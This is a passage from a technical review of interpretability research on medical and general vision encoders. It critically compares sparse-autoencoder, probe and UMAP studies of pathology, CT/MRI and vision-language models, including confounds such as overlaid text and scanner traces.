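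Most of the gap between the pathology and general encoders is present in their raw embeddings, before any sparse autoencoder is trained. When the researchers scored the main directions of variation in those embeddings, the pathology encoders averaged 0.17 and the general ones 0.07.

### A panel full of immune cells

Because 31 of the 52 identities are immune, a plain average would mostly measure immune cells. Averaging by class prevents this but gives more weight to identities in small classes. Fat cells, pancreatic hormone cells and Schwann cells (which wrap nerve fibres) together form one class, so each counts for 1/15 of BioScore, while each immune identity counts for 1/155.

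The pancreatic hormone cells therefore contribute about 0.032 of the 0.126 gap, or a quarter. If every identity counted equally, the gap would shrink to about 0.10. The ranking of the two families does not depend on the weighting, because the study's significance tests weight all identities equally and still separate every pathology encoder from every general one. But the size of the gap depends on which cells the panels cover. It is smallest for the two endothelial identities, at 0.02, and larger for immune cells, at 0.08, and cancer cells, at 0.11.

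### Do the two families always separate?

The clean split in BioScore may partly reflect the choice of pathology encoders. *CellPath-Bench* compares 28 pathology encoders with two DINOv3 models, and the two families' scores overlap. Zhao and colleagues took each encoder's output at the position of a cell's nucleus and trained linear probes on it to sort the cells into nine types. The labels came from Xenium data on 25 sections with about seven million cells. Scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms for each type and averages the results across types. The maximum is 100.

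When the training and test cells came from different regions of the same section, H-Optimus-1 scored 36.7 and DINOv3-L 30.4. Four of the pathology encoders did worse than DINOv3-L. When the probe classified cells from an organ absent from its training data, DINOv3-L scored 18.4 and CHIEF's image encoder 17.8, although CHIEF is well ahead in BioScore. The rankings may differ because the output at a nucleus keeps details that an embedding of the whole patch loses. If so, BioScore understates what DINOv3 represents about single cells.

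*CellPath-Bench* kept 25 of its original 52 sections, choosing those where the gene-based labels agreed best with labels from a model that classifies cells by their appearance. This biases the benchmark towards cells whose type is visible in the image, which may be the ones general models handle best.

Other tests of DINOv3 on pathology images also give mixed results. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found it no better than a generic ResNet50 at classifying whole slides, and far behind UNI. Yet a DINOv3 model won a 2025 contest to recognise atypical mitoses (abnormal cell divisions). *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images* reports that the model's developers trained only 1.3 million additional parameters. General features appear to be a good starting point for work on cells, but fine-tuning can create features that the frozen encoder lacked.

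### The missing untrained encoder

BioScore does not include an encoder with random weights, but recent work suggests that it should. In *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained encoders on several microscopy benchmarks, including the prediction of gene expression from stained tissue. Simple baselines such as untrained encoders did about as well as the best trained models in a considerable share of the tests. They also reduced tissue images to line drawings that connect neighbouring nuclei, without stain or cell shape, and the drawings retained much of the useful information.

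As with the probes for race on chest X-rays, testing an untrained encoder would show how much of the general models' scores comes from their training. Training on photographs may contribute little to their probe score of 0.75 for T cells if any network can easily detect dense, dark patches. The test would not close the gap between pathology and general models.

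## Anatomical features of CT and MRI in a biomedical and a general model

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested two models on CT and MRI scans and scored their features by the organs in view. They found more clearly interpretable features in the general model DINOv3 than in BiomedParse, a model trained on biomedical images, whereas in BioScore every pathology encoder beat the general models on cell types. They concluded that the richness of a model's representation matters more for interpretability than how closely its training images match the medical domain. DINOv3 seems to have features that follow anatomy, but the study doesn't show why they score higher than BiomedParse's. The two models differ in much more than their training images, and the main score covers only the ten best features in each dictionary.

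### Two encoders and one set of scans

The images come from TotalSegmentator, a public collection of scans in which organs, bones, muscles and vessels are outlined. Wesp and colleagues cut 1,228 CT and 616 MRI scans into 909,873 two-dimensional slices, each labeled with the structures it shows. They kept all scans from three of the ten institutions for testing.

DINOv3 represents each slice as 1,024 numbers, and BiomedParse uses 1,536. A third network with BiomedParse's architecture but random weights served as a control. For each network, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders in 32 configurations, combining four sets of dictionary sizes with eight settings for the number of active features.

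*BiomedParse* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is not a purely medical model, because its image encoder started from Focal, a general vision network. The model was then trained to outline whatever object a text prompt names, such as a tumour in a brain MRI, using 3.4 million outlined and named objects from nine kinds of biomedical image, including pathology slides. These objects included organs, so BiomedParse learned anatomy from labels. Wesp and colleagues write that anatomical concepts emerge from self-supervised training, without explicit labels, which can be true of DINOv3 but not of BiomedParse.

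### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Wesp and colleagues used Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced for language models in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The method was designed to solve a problem with large dictionaries, in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder replaces general features with specific ones so that fewer features are active. In one of the paper's examples, a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" because a separate feature responded to it instead.

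The same could happen with anatomy. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for the abdomen and can add one for the liver. On slices that show the liver, a single "abdomen with liver" feature can represent both, so the abdomen feature does not activate there. It then looks like a strange feature for abdomens without livers.

A Matryoshka autoencoder prevents this by making the first part of the dictionary work alone. The largest version in the study has 8,192 features in a fixed order, and it rebuilds every embedding four times, from the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. If x̂ₘ is the version rebuilt from the first *m* features, the training loss is, apart from a constant factor,

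L = ¼ (‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖²)

If the abdomen feature is among the first 128 and the liver feature comes later, silencing the abdomen feature on liver slices worsens the first reconstruction, which uses only those 128 features. The abdomen feature therefore stays active, and later features add detail.

Training fixes only the average number of active features per slice. With an average of 20 and batches of 2,048 slices, it keeps the 40,960 largest values in each batch, so a slice through many organs can use more than 20 features and a simpler slice can use fewer.

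As intended, features at the deepest level were typically active on fewer slices than features at the first level. In the configuration chosen for each model, the median DINOv3 feature was active on about 17,000 slices at the first level and 152 at the deepest. For BiomedParse, the medians were about 40,000 and 1,200.

### Scoring a feature by the organs in view

To measure how monosemantic a feature is, Wesp and colleagues took the ten slices on which it was most active and multiplied two numbers:

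M = coherence × specificity

Coherence measures whether the slices show the same structures. For each pair of slices, it divides the number of structures that appear in both by the number that appear in either, then averages over all pairs. Specificity measures whether the slices show few structures. It counts how often each of 121 labelled structures appears, then takes the entropy *H* of their shares, as the PLUTO study did for cell types:

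specificity = 1 − H / log 121

Specificity is 1 if only one structure ever appears and 0 if all 121 appear equally often.

The table works through three hypothetical features, using three slices each instead of ten.

| Feature | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Coherence | Specificity | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | brain, skull | brain, skull | brain | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Liver, in three patients | liver, aorta, stomach, spleen | liver, aorta, kidney, colon | liver, aorta, lung, heart | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
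| Upper abdomen, in one patient | liver, aorta, stomach, spleen | liver, aorta, stomach, spleen | liver, aorta, stomach, spleen | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second feature is the best liver detector of the three because it responds to the liver at any height and in any patient, yet it has the lowest score. The score is higher when a feature's top slices show the same region and contain few labelled structures, so it does not measure how well the feature follows one organ. Features that respond to slices through the trunk are particularly likely to score low because the labels include many bones. In the first version of TotalSegmentator, 59 of the 104 labelled structures were bones (Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues, *TotalSegmentator*, 2022).

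The third feature shows a more serious problem, which is that the score does not require the ten slices to come from different patients. Neighbouring slices of one scan contain nearly the same structures, and the average scan in the study supplied 493 slices, so a feature that responds to one patient's abdomen could score very well. This may favour DINOv3, whose median feature at the deepest level is active on fewer slices than one average scan contains. Allowing only one slice per patient would remove the problem.

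### The general model's lead

The first two rows of the table show the range across the 32 configurations. R² is the share of the variation in the embeddings that the autoencoder reconstructs, and a dash means the paper reports no value.

| Measure | DINOv3 | BiomedParse | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity, ten best features | 0.356–0.714 | 0.036–0.394 | 0.038–0.202 |
| Reconstruction (R²) | 0.649–0.841 | 0.890–0.941 | 0.587–0.915 |
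| AUC for anatomy, full embedding | 0.912 | 0.907 | – |
| Share of that AUC kept with ten features | 82.4% | 87.8% | – |
| Correct description ranked first | 83 of 100 | 70 of 100 | – |

The AUCs from the full embeddings are almost equal, so a classifier can read anatomy about equally well from either model. The models differ in how closely their individual sparse features match the organ labels. The two ranges of monosemanticity scores barely overlap, so the choice of configuration cannot explain the gap. A feature would score about 0.714 if its ten slices all showed the same four structures, and about 0.394 if they all showed the same 18.

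For the last row, Wesp and colleagues took the 100 most monosemantic features of each model. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, described each feature from five of its top 20 slices, chosen to be as different as possible, and from recorded facts such as scan type and patient age. A separate run of MedGemma then used the same five slices to rank the description against four from other features. Random guessing would rank the correct description first 20% of the time.

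This comparison is fairer than the one between the two mammography models because the same labelling model described the features of both targets. The test is still fairly easy. The judge can correctly pick a description that says only "axial CT of the chest" if the other four are about heads and knees, and never has to predict which new slices will activate the feature. The gap between 83 and 70 is also modest. If the true rates were equal and the features independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time.

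The autoencoders chosen for this test also differed in sparsity, with an average of 160 active features over the full dictionary for BiomedParse and 40 for DINOv3. Sparser dictionaries tended to score higher on monosemanticity in both models, so DINOv3's sparser configuration may explain some of its lead in the description test.

When a classifier could use only ten features, it did better with BiomedParse's than with DINOv3's. The percentages in the table overstate both models' results, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, which is already 55% of BiomedParse's full 0.907. If the percentages are simple ratios, ten features give an AUC of about 0.80 for BiomedParse and 0.75 for DINOv3, which keeps 73% of BiomedParse's advantage over guessing and 61% of DINOv3's. A few BiomedParse features therefore carry more information about anatomy than the same number of DINOv3 features, even though the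 top slices for BiomedParse's features look less uniform.

Wesp and colleagues also searched for images using text. A language model picked the features whose descriptions matched a query for an axial abdominal CT of an elderly patient. DINOv3's features retrieved abdominal CT slices, while BiomedParse's retrieved chest slices. Wesp and colleagues present this as a proof of concept because they tried only one query.

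### What the untrained network shows

Autoencoders reconstructed the untrained network's embeddings with an R² of up to 0.915, higher than the best result for DINOv3. Yet the untrained network's AUC for anatomy was only 0.606 to 0.651. Good reconstruction therefore shows only that a few active features can approximate the embedding, not that the autoencoder has found meaningful features or that the embedding contains any. Approximation may be easy if a random network's outputs mostly follow simple properties such as overall brightness. DINOv3's lower R² may mean that its embeddings vary in more ways, which would make them harder to compress.

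Wesp and colleagues set the brightness range of each CT scan according to the type of examination, so contrast alone gives a clue to the body region. This cannot easily explain DINOv3's monosemanticity score of 0.714, because the untrained control network received the same images and its best score was 0.202.

The untrained network's ten best features scored between 0.038 and 0.202, largely within BiomedParse's range of 0.036 to 0.394, although Wesp and colleagues write that the untrained network falls well below both trained models. In at least one configuration, BiomedParse's ten best features scored no higher than the untrained network's.

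The study had no untrained version of DINOv3 as a control, so part of that model's lead could come from its vision transformer architecture. The researchers also left the untrained network out of the description test because, they argued, it lacks semantic structure. Research on language models suggests that a control matters most in this kind of test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. A second language model described the features, and its descriptions often predicted their activity about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few particular words. In radiology, the equivalent could be a feature that responds to bright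 ovals on a black background, whose activity the description "axial MRI of the head" would predict well.

### Ten features out of thousands

The largest dictionaries have 8,192 features, so their monosemanticity scores are based on about one feature in 800. Because the score measures only how good a model's best features are, two models could have very different scores even if their dictionaries are equally interpretable overall.

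BiomedParse is slightly ahead of DINOv3 on a broader count. Wesp and colleagues call a feature coherent if its coherence is above the average for random sets of ten slices. In the chosen configurations, BiomedParse has 3,682 coherent features, 2,610 of them at the deepest level, and DINOv3 has 3,577, 2,361 of them at the deepest level. These figures could also mean that 2,610 of BiomedParse's 3,682 deepest features are coherent (71%), compared with 2,361 of DINOv3's 3,577 (66%).

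This count is weak evidence for BiomedParse because a large share of random sets must also have above-average coherence and would pass the same test. Plotting the scores of all active features in both models would be a more useful comparison. If DINOv3 led only among the top ten, its lead would be weak evidence about its representation as a whole.

The scores also depend on which body regions the ten features cover. Head slices contain fewer labelled structures than abdominal slices, so if DINOv3's best features were mostly for heads and BiomedParse's mostly for abdomens, DINOv3 would score higher even if both sets followed their regions perfectly.

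### Organ labels on scans that contain disease

The CT scans in TotalSegmentator include pathological cases, although Wesp and colleagues wrongly list the exclusion of such cases as a limitation. Wasserthal and colleagues sampled the scans at random from routine hospital work, and 645 of the 1,204 patients in the first version had a tumour, an injury, inflammation or another abnormality. Of the rest, 404 had no sign of disease and 155 had no report. Wasserthal and colleagues did leave out some scans in which structures were too ambiguous to outline, for example because disease had distorted them. The second version, with the 1,228 CT scans that Wesp and colleagues used, also comes from routine clinical practice, as *nnSAM2* (2025) notes.

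The images therefore show disease that the labels don't cover. This is worse for the comparison than if all the scans were healthy, because a good disease feature can lower a model's score. A feature that responded to metastases in the liver, lung and spine would have low coherence because its top slices would show different organs. BiomedParse learned to outline tumours and other abnormalities, so it may well have more such features than DINOv3. The study cannot test this, and its results apply only to normal anatomy.

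### How DINOv3 handles disease

Other researchers have measured DINOv3's performance on diseases, but not that of its individual features. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, the benchmark in which DINOv3 did poorly on pathology slides, also tests the frozen encoder on radiology. The table gives the best DINOv3 result for each task. Dice measures the overlap between a predicted outline and the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

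| Task | DINOv3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 14 findings on chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.787 | 0.777 (BiomedCLIP) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.871 | 0.883 (BiomedCLIP) |
| 18 abnormalities on chest CT (AUC) | 0.798 | 0.731 (CT-CLIP) |
| Outlining the liver (Dice) | 84.1 | 96.2 (nnU-Net) |
| Outlining tumours on PET/CT (Dice) | 14.5 | 62.5 (VSmTrans) |

BiomedCLIP and CT-CLIP are medical vision-language models, while nnU-Net and VSmTrans are segmentation networks. DINOv3 performs about as well as the medical models at recognising abnormalities on X-rays and CT, although CT-CLIP is a fairly weak comparison because it was trained on only about 50,000 examples. DINOv3 does much worse on PET. The benchmark paper attributes this to DINOv3 having learned to recognise structures and shapes, which matter in CT and X-rays, whereas PET shows metabolic activity through the uptake of a tracer.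 If so, the organ labels in TotalSegmentator test DINOv3 on the kind of concept it represents best.

Testing a general model with its encoder frozen may also understate what it can do with a little further training. Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*, added about 1.3 million trainable parameters per task to DINOv3 and to MedImageInsight, a medical model. Both averaged an AUC of 0.894 on ten tasks, which included organ injuries on CT and torn shoulder tendons on MRI. In another comparison, their method raised DINOv3's AUC by 0.11 over averaging its frozen slice embeddings. They argue that frozen general features capture subtle findings poorly. But their method also learns which slices to emphasise, so the gain doesn't come entirely from better features.

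How well a model detects small findings also depends on image resolution. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, fine-tuned DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2, on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections. DINOv3 had no consistent advantage with images 224 pixels wide. At 512 pixels it did better on most of the adult collections, and the higher resolution helped most with abnormalities that were small and localised or defined by a fine boundary. Results for large structures changed little. Neither DINOv3 nor the higher resolution significantly improved results on children's X-rays. A frozen DINOv3 with 7 billion parameters did worse than fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million.

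Dental X-rays show a similar contrast between easy and hard findings. In *DinoDental* (2026), DINOv3 slightly outperformed networks trained with labels on panoramic X-rays, but tooth decay remained difficult for every model.

### Richness or domain alignment?

Wesp and colleagues' conclusion compares two possible causes, but the study measures neither of them separately. They give no measure of how rich a representation is. BiomedParse is the better match for medical images, but it also differs from DINOv3 in the following ways:

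| | DINOv3 | BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Vision transformer | Focal network |
| Training task | Match different views of an image, without labels | Outline the object named in a prompt |
| Training images | About 1.7 billion | About 1.1 million |

Any of these could explain the difference in scores, and the training task is a plausible candidate. DINOv3 is trained to produce a useful summary of a whole image, and the autoencoders receive such a summary for each slice. BiomedParse is trained mainly to identify which pixels belong to a named object, so it may represent a liver very clearly at the liver's position in the image but less clearly in a single vector for the whole slice.

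Comparisons between more similar models suggest that medical training helps performance. *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff, 2026) compares DINOv3 with two versions of Curia, a model trained on CT and MRI. All three are vision transformers with the same patch size and 768 numbers per patch. DINOv3 was generally slightly worse at predicting tumour stage, two-year survival and type of lung cancer. But it received slices 256 pixels wide, while Curia's were 512, so the gap may come from resolution, as Neukirch and colleagues acknowledge.

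In *MedDINOv3*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by further training DINOv3 itself on 3.87 million CT slices. They then fine-tuned the network from different starting weights to outline abdominal organs in AMOS22, a collection of CT and MRI scans, and compared the results.

| Network design | Starting weights | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Random | 78.39 |
| Basic | DINOv3 | 81.35 |
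| Improved | DINOv3 | 85.51 |
| Improved | DINOv3 with further CT training | 87.38 |

Starting from general features added 3.0 points in the basic design, and further CT training added 1.9 points in the improved design. The 1.9-point gain may be inflated because the CT training slices included scans from AMOS22 itself. All the results come from a single split of the data.

These studies measure performance, which can improve without the features becoming easier to interpret. To test the claim about interpretability, researchers could train the same sparse autoencoder on DINOv3 before and after the CT training and compare the scores of all features, not just the ten best. If domain alignment matters little, the scores should hardly change. *DINOv2 for PET* (2026) describes three small vision transformers of the same design that would also suit such a test, one trained on photographs, one on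 radiology images such as CT and MRI, and one on PET. Even these are not perfectly matched, since the radiology model was trained on 1.35 million images, about a hundredth as many as the photograph model.

None of these tests would show whether the models share concepts. Wesp and colleagues did not match features between DINOv3 and BiomedParse, leaving that to future work. Both models might have a feature for the same view of the kidneys, cleaner in DINOv3, or their best features might respond to different parts of the body. Both encoders processed the same slices, so a first test could correlate each feature in one dictionary with every feature in the other.

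## Lesions and overlaid text in medical and general vision-language models

The organ labels in the CT and MRI study could not show whether either model had features for disease. In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) compared medical and general vision-language models on eight collections labelled by disease, from brain MRI to photographs of skin. They found no significant advantage from medical training and concluded that a better text encoder matters more, but their scores suggest that medical training helps more than they concluded. They also found that both kinds of model group breast ultrasound images by the words and marks written on them, so a classifier can use features unrelated to disease.

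### Maps, classifiers and masks

Takeda and Sakai worked only with the models' image embeddings. They first mapped these to two dimensions with UMAP, which finds each image's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and arranges the images on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. Images in a cluster have similar embeddings, but the map doesn't show why. For brain MRI, the map from the general model LLM2CLIP has one cluster for each of the three directions in which scanners slice the head, and a fourth made up mostly of images without tumours. Tumour types separate only within the clusters. A concept that accounts for little of the variation among embeddings may not be visible on such a map. The layout also depends on UMAP's settings. Takeda and Sakai tried many settings and published the maps they considered most representative.

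They then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the full embeddings. This linear probe places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and it can find differences that the map doesn't show. A high score shows that the embedding contains information that correlates with the diagnosis, but that information may not be about the lesion.

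The third tool, RISE, estimates which parts of the image the classifier relies on. It hides random parts of the image, here 4,096 times, and records the classifier's score each time. A pixel's importance is the average score over the versions in which it was visible. RISE shows where the evidence is but not which property of that region matters. In the published brain example, it highlighted both the tumour and the area around the eyes. That area may have helped the classifier by showing the level of the slice, if some tumour types appear mostly at certain levels.

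### What the classifiers could read

The table gives the SVM's accuracy in per cent. SigLIP is a general vision-language model similar to CLIP, and MedSigLIP is SigLIP trained further on medical images. The last column gives the model specialised in each kind of image, where the study had one.

| Images and task | SigLIP | MedSigLIP | LLM2CLIP | DINOv2 | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
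| Brain MRI, tumours | 95 | 97 | 94 | 92 | – |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 94 | – |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 95 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 92 (CXR-CLIP) |
| Breast ultrasound, tumours | 78 | 82 | 82 | 76 | – |
| Breast tissue, tumours | 85 | 87 | 87 | 85 | 91 (UNI) |
| Cervical cells, 29 classes | 59 | 64 | 60 | 58 | – |
| Retina, diabetic eye disease | 53 | 66 | 59 | 59 | 67 (FLAIR) |
| Skin, lesion type | 76 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 74 (MONET) |

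General models come close to medical ones on most of these tasks, and LLM2CLIP outperforms the skin model MONET. Specialised models do clearly better than general ones on breast tissue and retinal photographs. LLM2CLIP scores 8 points below FLAIR on the retina, although Takeda and Sakai describe the two as comparable. FLAIR's score is also hard to interpret because the model had trained on this collection of photographs.

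The chest CT task provides little evidence about CT concepts. The best model on it was UNI, a pathology encoder, which scored 96%, and an ordinary ResNet50 scored 94%. The study has no random-weights control.

SigLIP and MedSigLIP are the most closely matched pair, and MedSigLIP does better on all eight collections, by an average of 4.4 points. The largest gain, 13 points, is on the retinal collection. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedSigLIP's training data included about 199,000 labelled retinal photographs from EyePACS, a screening collection for the same disease. The average gain on the other seven collections is 3.1 points. Some of that gain may come from higher resolution, since MedSigLIP takes images 448 pixels wide and many SigLIP versions take smaller ones.

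Takeda and Sakai base their conclusion partly on maps, and their main example is a poor test. They found no clear difference between the maps from LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about images, and those from its medical version, LLaVA-Med. But according to *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), LLaVA-Med's developers took its image encoder from CLIP and kept it frozen throughout both stages of medical training. The two models' maps should therefore be similar even if medical training can change an image encoder.

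The maps and the classification results are also inconsistent for cervical cells. Takeda and Sakai mapped several types of microbe and found clear clusters in general models and in CXR-CLIP, a chest X-ray model, but not in three models trained on figures from medical papers. They suggest that noisy figures, including charts and formulas, damaged the features. On the whole cervical collection, CXR-CLIP has the lowest accuracy of any model, at 46%. BiomedCLIP, one of the three models without clear clusters, scores 58%, one percentage point above a CLIP model of the same design. Both results can be correct, since the microbes are only some of the collection's 29 classes, but the maps are weak evidence that training on these figures harmed the features.

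In the newer *DDxBasis* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer of MedSigLIP, a medical model, also beat one on the last layer of DINOv3, a general model, on all five datasets, by 1.0 to 8.7 points. But when classifiers from different layers were combined, DINOv3 led on three datasets and tied on a fourth. MedSigLIP stayed ahead only on chest images, where its input had twice the resolution of DINOv3's. DINOv3's earlier layers evidently contain useful information that a probe on its last layer misses.

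### Does a better text encoder explain LLM2CLIP?

A text encoder can affect image features because CLIP learns to match each image's embedding to its caption's. If two captions describe different things but get similar embeddings, training does little to separate the embeddings of their images. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2CLIP*, replaced CLIP's text encoder with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained Llama to give similar embeddings to captions of the same image and different embeddings to captions of different images, which the original model did poorly. They then froze it, added a small adaptor, and continued training the image encoder on up to 60 million captioned images.

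The new text encoder made CLIP much better at matching images with text. Further training with CLIP's own text encoder raised the share of images matched to the right caption only from 74.4% to 74.5%, whereas training with the language model raised it to 83.9%. The image features improved much less. The accuracy of a linear probe for ImageNet classes rose from 83.9% to 84.4% in one version of CLIP and from 84.8% to 85.2% in another. Like Takeda and Sakai's SVM, the probe doesn't use the text encoder, so its results are the closer comparison.

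On the medical collections, LLM2CLIP leads a CLIP model of similar size by an average of 3.9 points. It leads EVA02, another general model that Huang and colleagues used as a starting point, by an average of 1.8. Without the retinal photographs, these leads fall to 3.1 and 1.0 points, no larger than MedSigLIP's lead over SigLIP. DINOv2, which was trained without text, equals or beats LLM2CLIP on four of the eight collections.

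Takeda and Sakai also say that MedSigLIP uses a language model as its text encoder, which would support their explanation. But Google's *MedSigLIP model card* lists a text encoder with 400 million parameters that accepts at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words). The technical report describes MedSigLIP as SigLIP trained further on more than 33 million medical images and captions, mixed into the original data with a weight of 2%. MedSigLIP's gains are therefore better evidence for medical training than for larger text encoders. In pathology, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) similarly finds that language helps, but only narrowly, and that text prompts don't make classification more accurate.

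### Words on ultrasound images

Every model that Takeda and Sakai tested grouped some images in the breast ultrasound collection by the words and measurement lines on them. The map from LLaVA-Med has two small clusters, one of images marked "BREAST" and one of images marked "AXILLA" (armpit). Words such as "left" and "right" did not produce separate clusters, so Takeda and Sakai conclude that the embeddings reflect what the words mean. The clusters could also come from the tissue, because armpits and breasts look different on ultrasound. But RISE highlighted the words themselves when applied to a classifier trained on LLM2CLIP's embeddings.

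In their abstract, Takeda and Sakai describe general models as particularly vulnerable to overlaid text. Their results don't support this, since they report no significant difference between medical and general models and give no measure of the effect for each model.

Whether the annotations help a classifier depends on how they relate to the diagnosis. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, checked all 780 images in the collection.

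| | Benign | Malignant | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 437 | 210 | 133 |
| With text | 101 | 20 | 5 |
| With measurement marks | 96 | 31 | 0 |
| Showing the armpit | 28 | 15 | 27 |

No normal image has measurement marks, presumably because there was no lesion to measure. A classifier choosing between "benign" and "normal" can therefore rule out "normal" if the image has marks. But the annotations alone cannot account for the scores. "Benign" is the most common label with or without text, and with or without marks, so a classifier that used only one of these cues would always predict "benign" and be right 56% of the time, whereas the best models reached 82%.

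Part of that score may come from repeated images. Pawłowska and colleagues found that 155 images were copies of others in the collection, so a random split is likely to put the same lesion in both the training and test sets. Takeda and Sakai don't mention removing the copies.

Written text is thus a shared concept in the sense that its trace can be read from both kinds of model, though it is clinically irrelevant. Two models could reach the same accuracy on ultrasound because both detect tumours, because both detect marks, or because one does each. Changing the image can help distinguish these cases, which accuracy scores alone cannot do. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with ones for which the correct yes-or-no answer was the opposite. Four systems that did use the image still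 repeated their original answer on about half of the questions they had first answered correctly. Those systems also take a question as input, so their errors may not come from the image features.

### Switching text off inside a medical model

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) intervened inside versions of CLIP to test whether the models use written text. In these models, attention heads, which are small components of each layer, pass information from image patches to the CLS token. The researchers overlaid misleading words on photographs and trained linear probes at every layer to identify the word. The probes' accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

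To find the heads responsible, the researchers scored each head by the share of its attention to the image that fell on patches with text. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they set each head's contribution to the CLS token to zero and kept the change if it improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than one point. This switched off at most 10% of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with misleading words, and by up to 31 points on other collections of such images.

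The same procedure worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model for skin lesions built on a general CLIP model. On one melanoma collection, misleading words reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the text heads raised it to 81.4% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, at 84.4%. Written text therefore affects the medical model's predictions, as well as being readable from its embedding. The model may have inherited these heads from the general model, but Hufe and colleagues did not compare the two models' heads.

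Medical training might strengthen a model's features for overlaid text. Probes decoded words more accurately from a related chest X-ray model than from the skin model. Hufe and colleagues suggest this is because X-rays often carry markers such as "R" for the right side.

### Removing scanner features from a pathology model

Stains and scanners leave traces in pathology slides that most pathology encoders pick up, so a slide's origin can usually be identified without any text on it. PLUTO's deeper layers pick up these traces less than its early layers do. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the traces with a sparse autoencoder. They use "domain" to mean a scanner or a way of preparing tissue, not to distinguish medical images from photographs, and they tested no general model.

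Witte and colleagues used small round samples of prostate cancer tissue, 8,141 of which had been scanned on both scanner A and scanner B. A pathology encoder, H0-mini, turned each image patch into 768 numbers, and the sparse autoencoder turned these into 3,840 features, which they averaged over each sample. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart. Because both scanners had imaged the same tissue, the features that helped had to reflect the scanner and not the patient. They ranked the features by their weight in this classifier, from those pointing most strongly to scanner B to those pointing most strongly to scanner A. They set the top 256 or the top 3,500 to zero and trained a second linear classifier, using only scanner A images, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

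The table gives the AUC for relapse, in per cent. The last four rows are conditions that none of the training covered.

| Test images | Original embedding | All sparse features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Other part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
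| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

The gains are small. On the two training scanners, most of the improvement comes from switching to sparse features, and removing 256 of them adds only about a quarter of a point. In the unseen conditions, the average is 61.0 after removing 256 features, compared with 61.4 for the original embedding. Removing 3,500 raises the average to 62.2, but performance on thin slices is still worse than with the original embedding.

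Witte and colleagues interpret the result for 3,500 features as a benefit of removing scanner information. Their ranking makes this doubtful, because the 340 features that remain are the ones that point most strongly to scanner A. The researchers also ranked features by the absolute size of their weight, which leaves the 340 features least informative about the scanner. On validation images from scanner A, those features reached an AUC of 68.8, compared with 71.4 for the 340 that point to scanner A. Information about relapse and the scanner therefore seems to overlap considerably in this dictionary. The gain in unseen conditions could come from giving the relapse classifier fewer features to overfit, and removing 3,500 features at random would test this.

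Witte and colleagues did use random removal as a control for a different measure. For each sample, they found the 20 samples with the most similar features, then compared how many had the same relapse outcome and how many came from the same data source, after adjusting for chance. Removing scanner features increased matches on relapse outcome relative to matches on data source, whereas removing up to about 1,000 random features changed little. This is better evidence that some features carry mostly scanner information, although the effect on prediction is small.

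Researchers could also use the method to test the ultrasound result. They could overlay words on copies of the same images, find the sparse features that distinguish the copies from the originals, and remove those features before training the tumour classifier. If accuracy fell more for a general model than for a medical one, that would be some evidence that general models are more vulnerable to text.

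## Medical neurons inside general multimodal models

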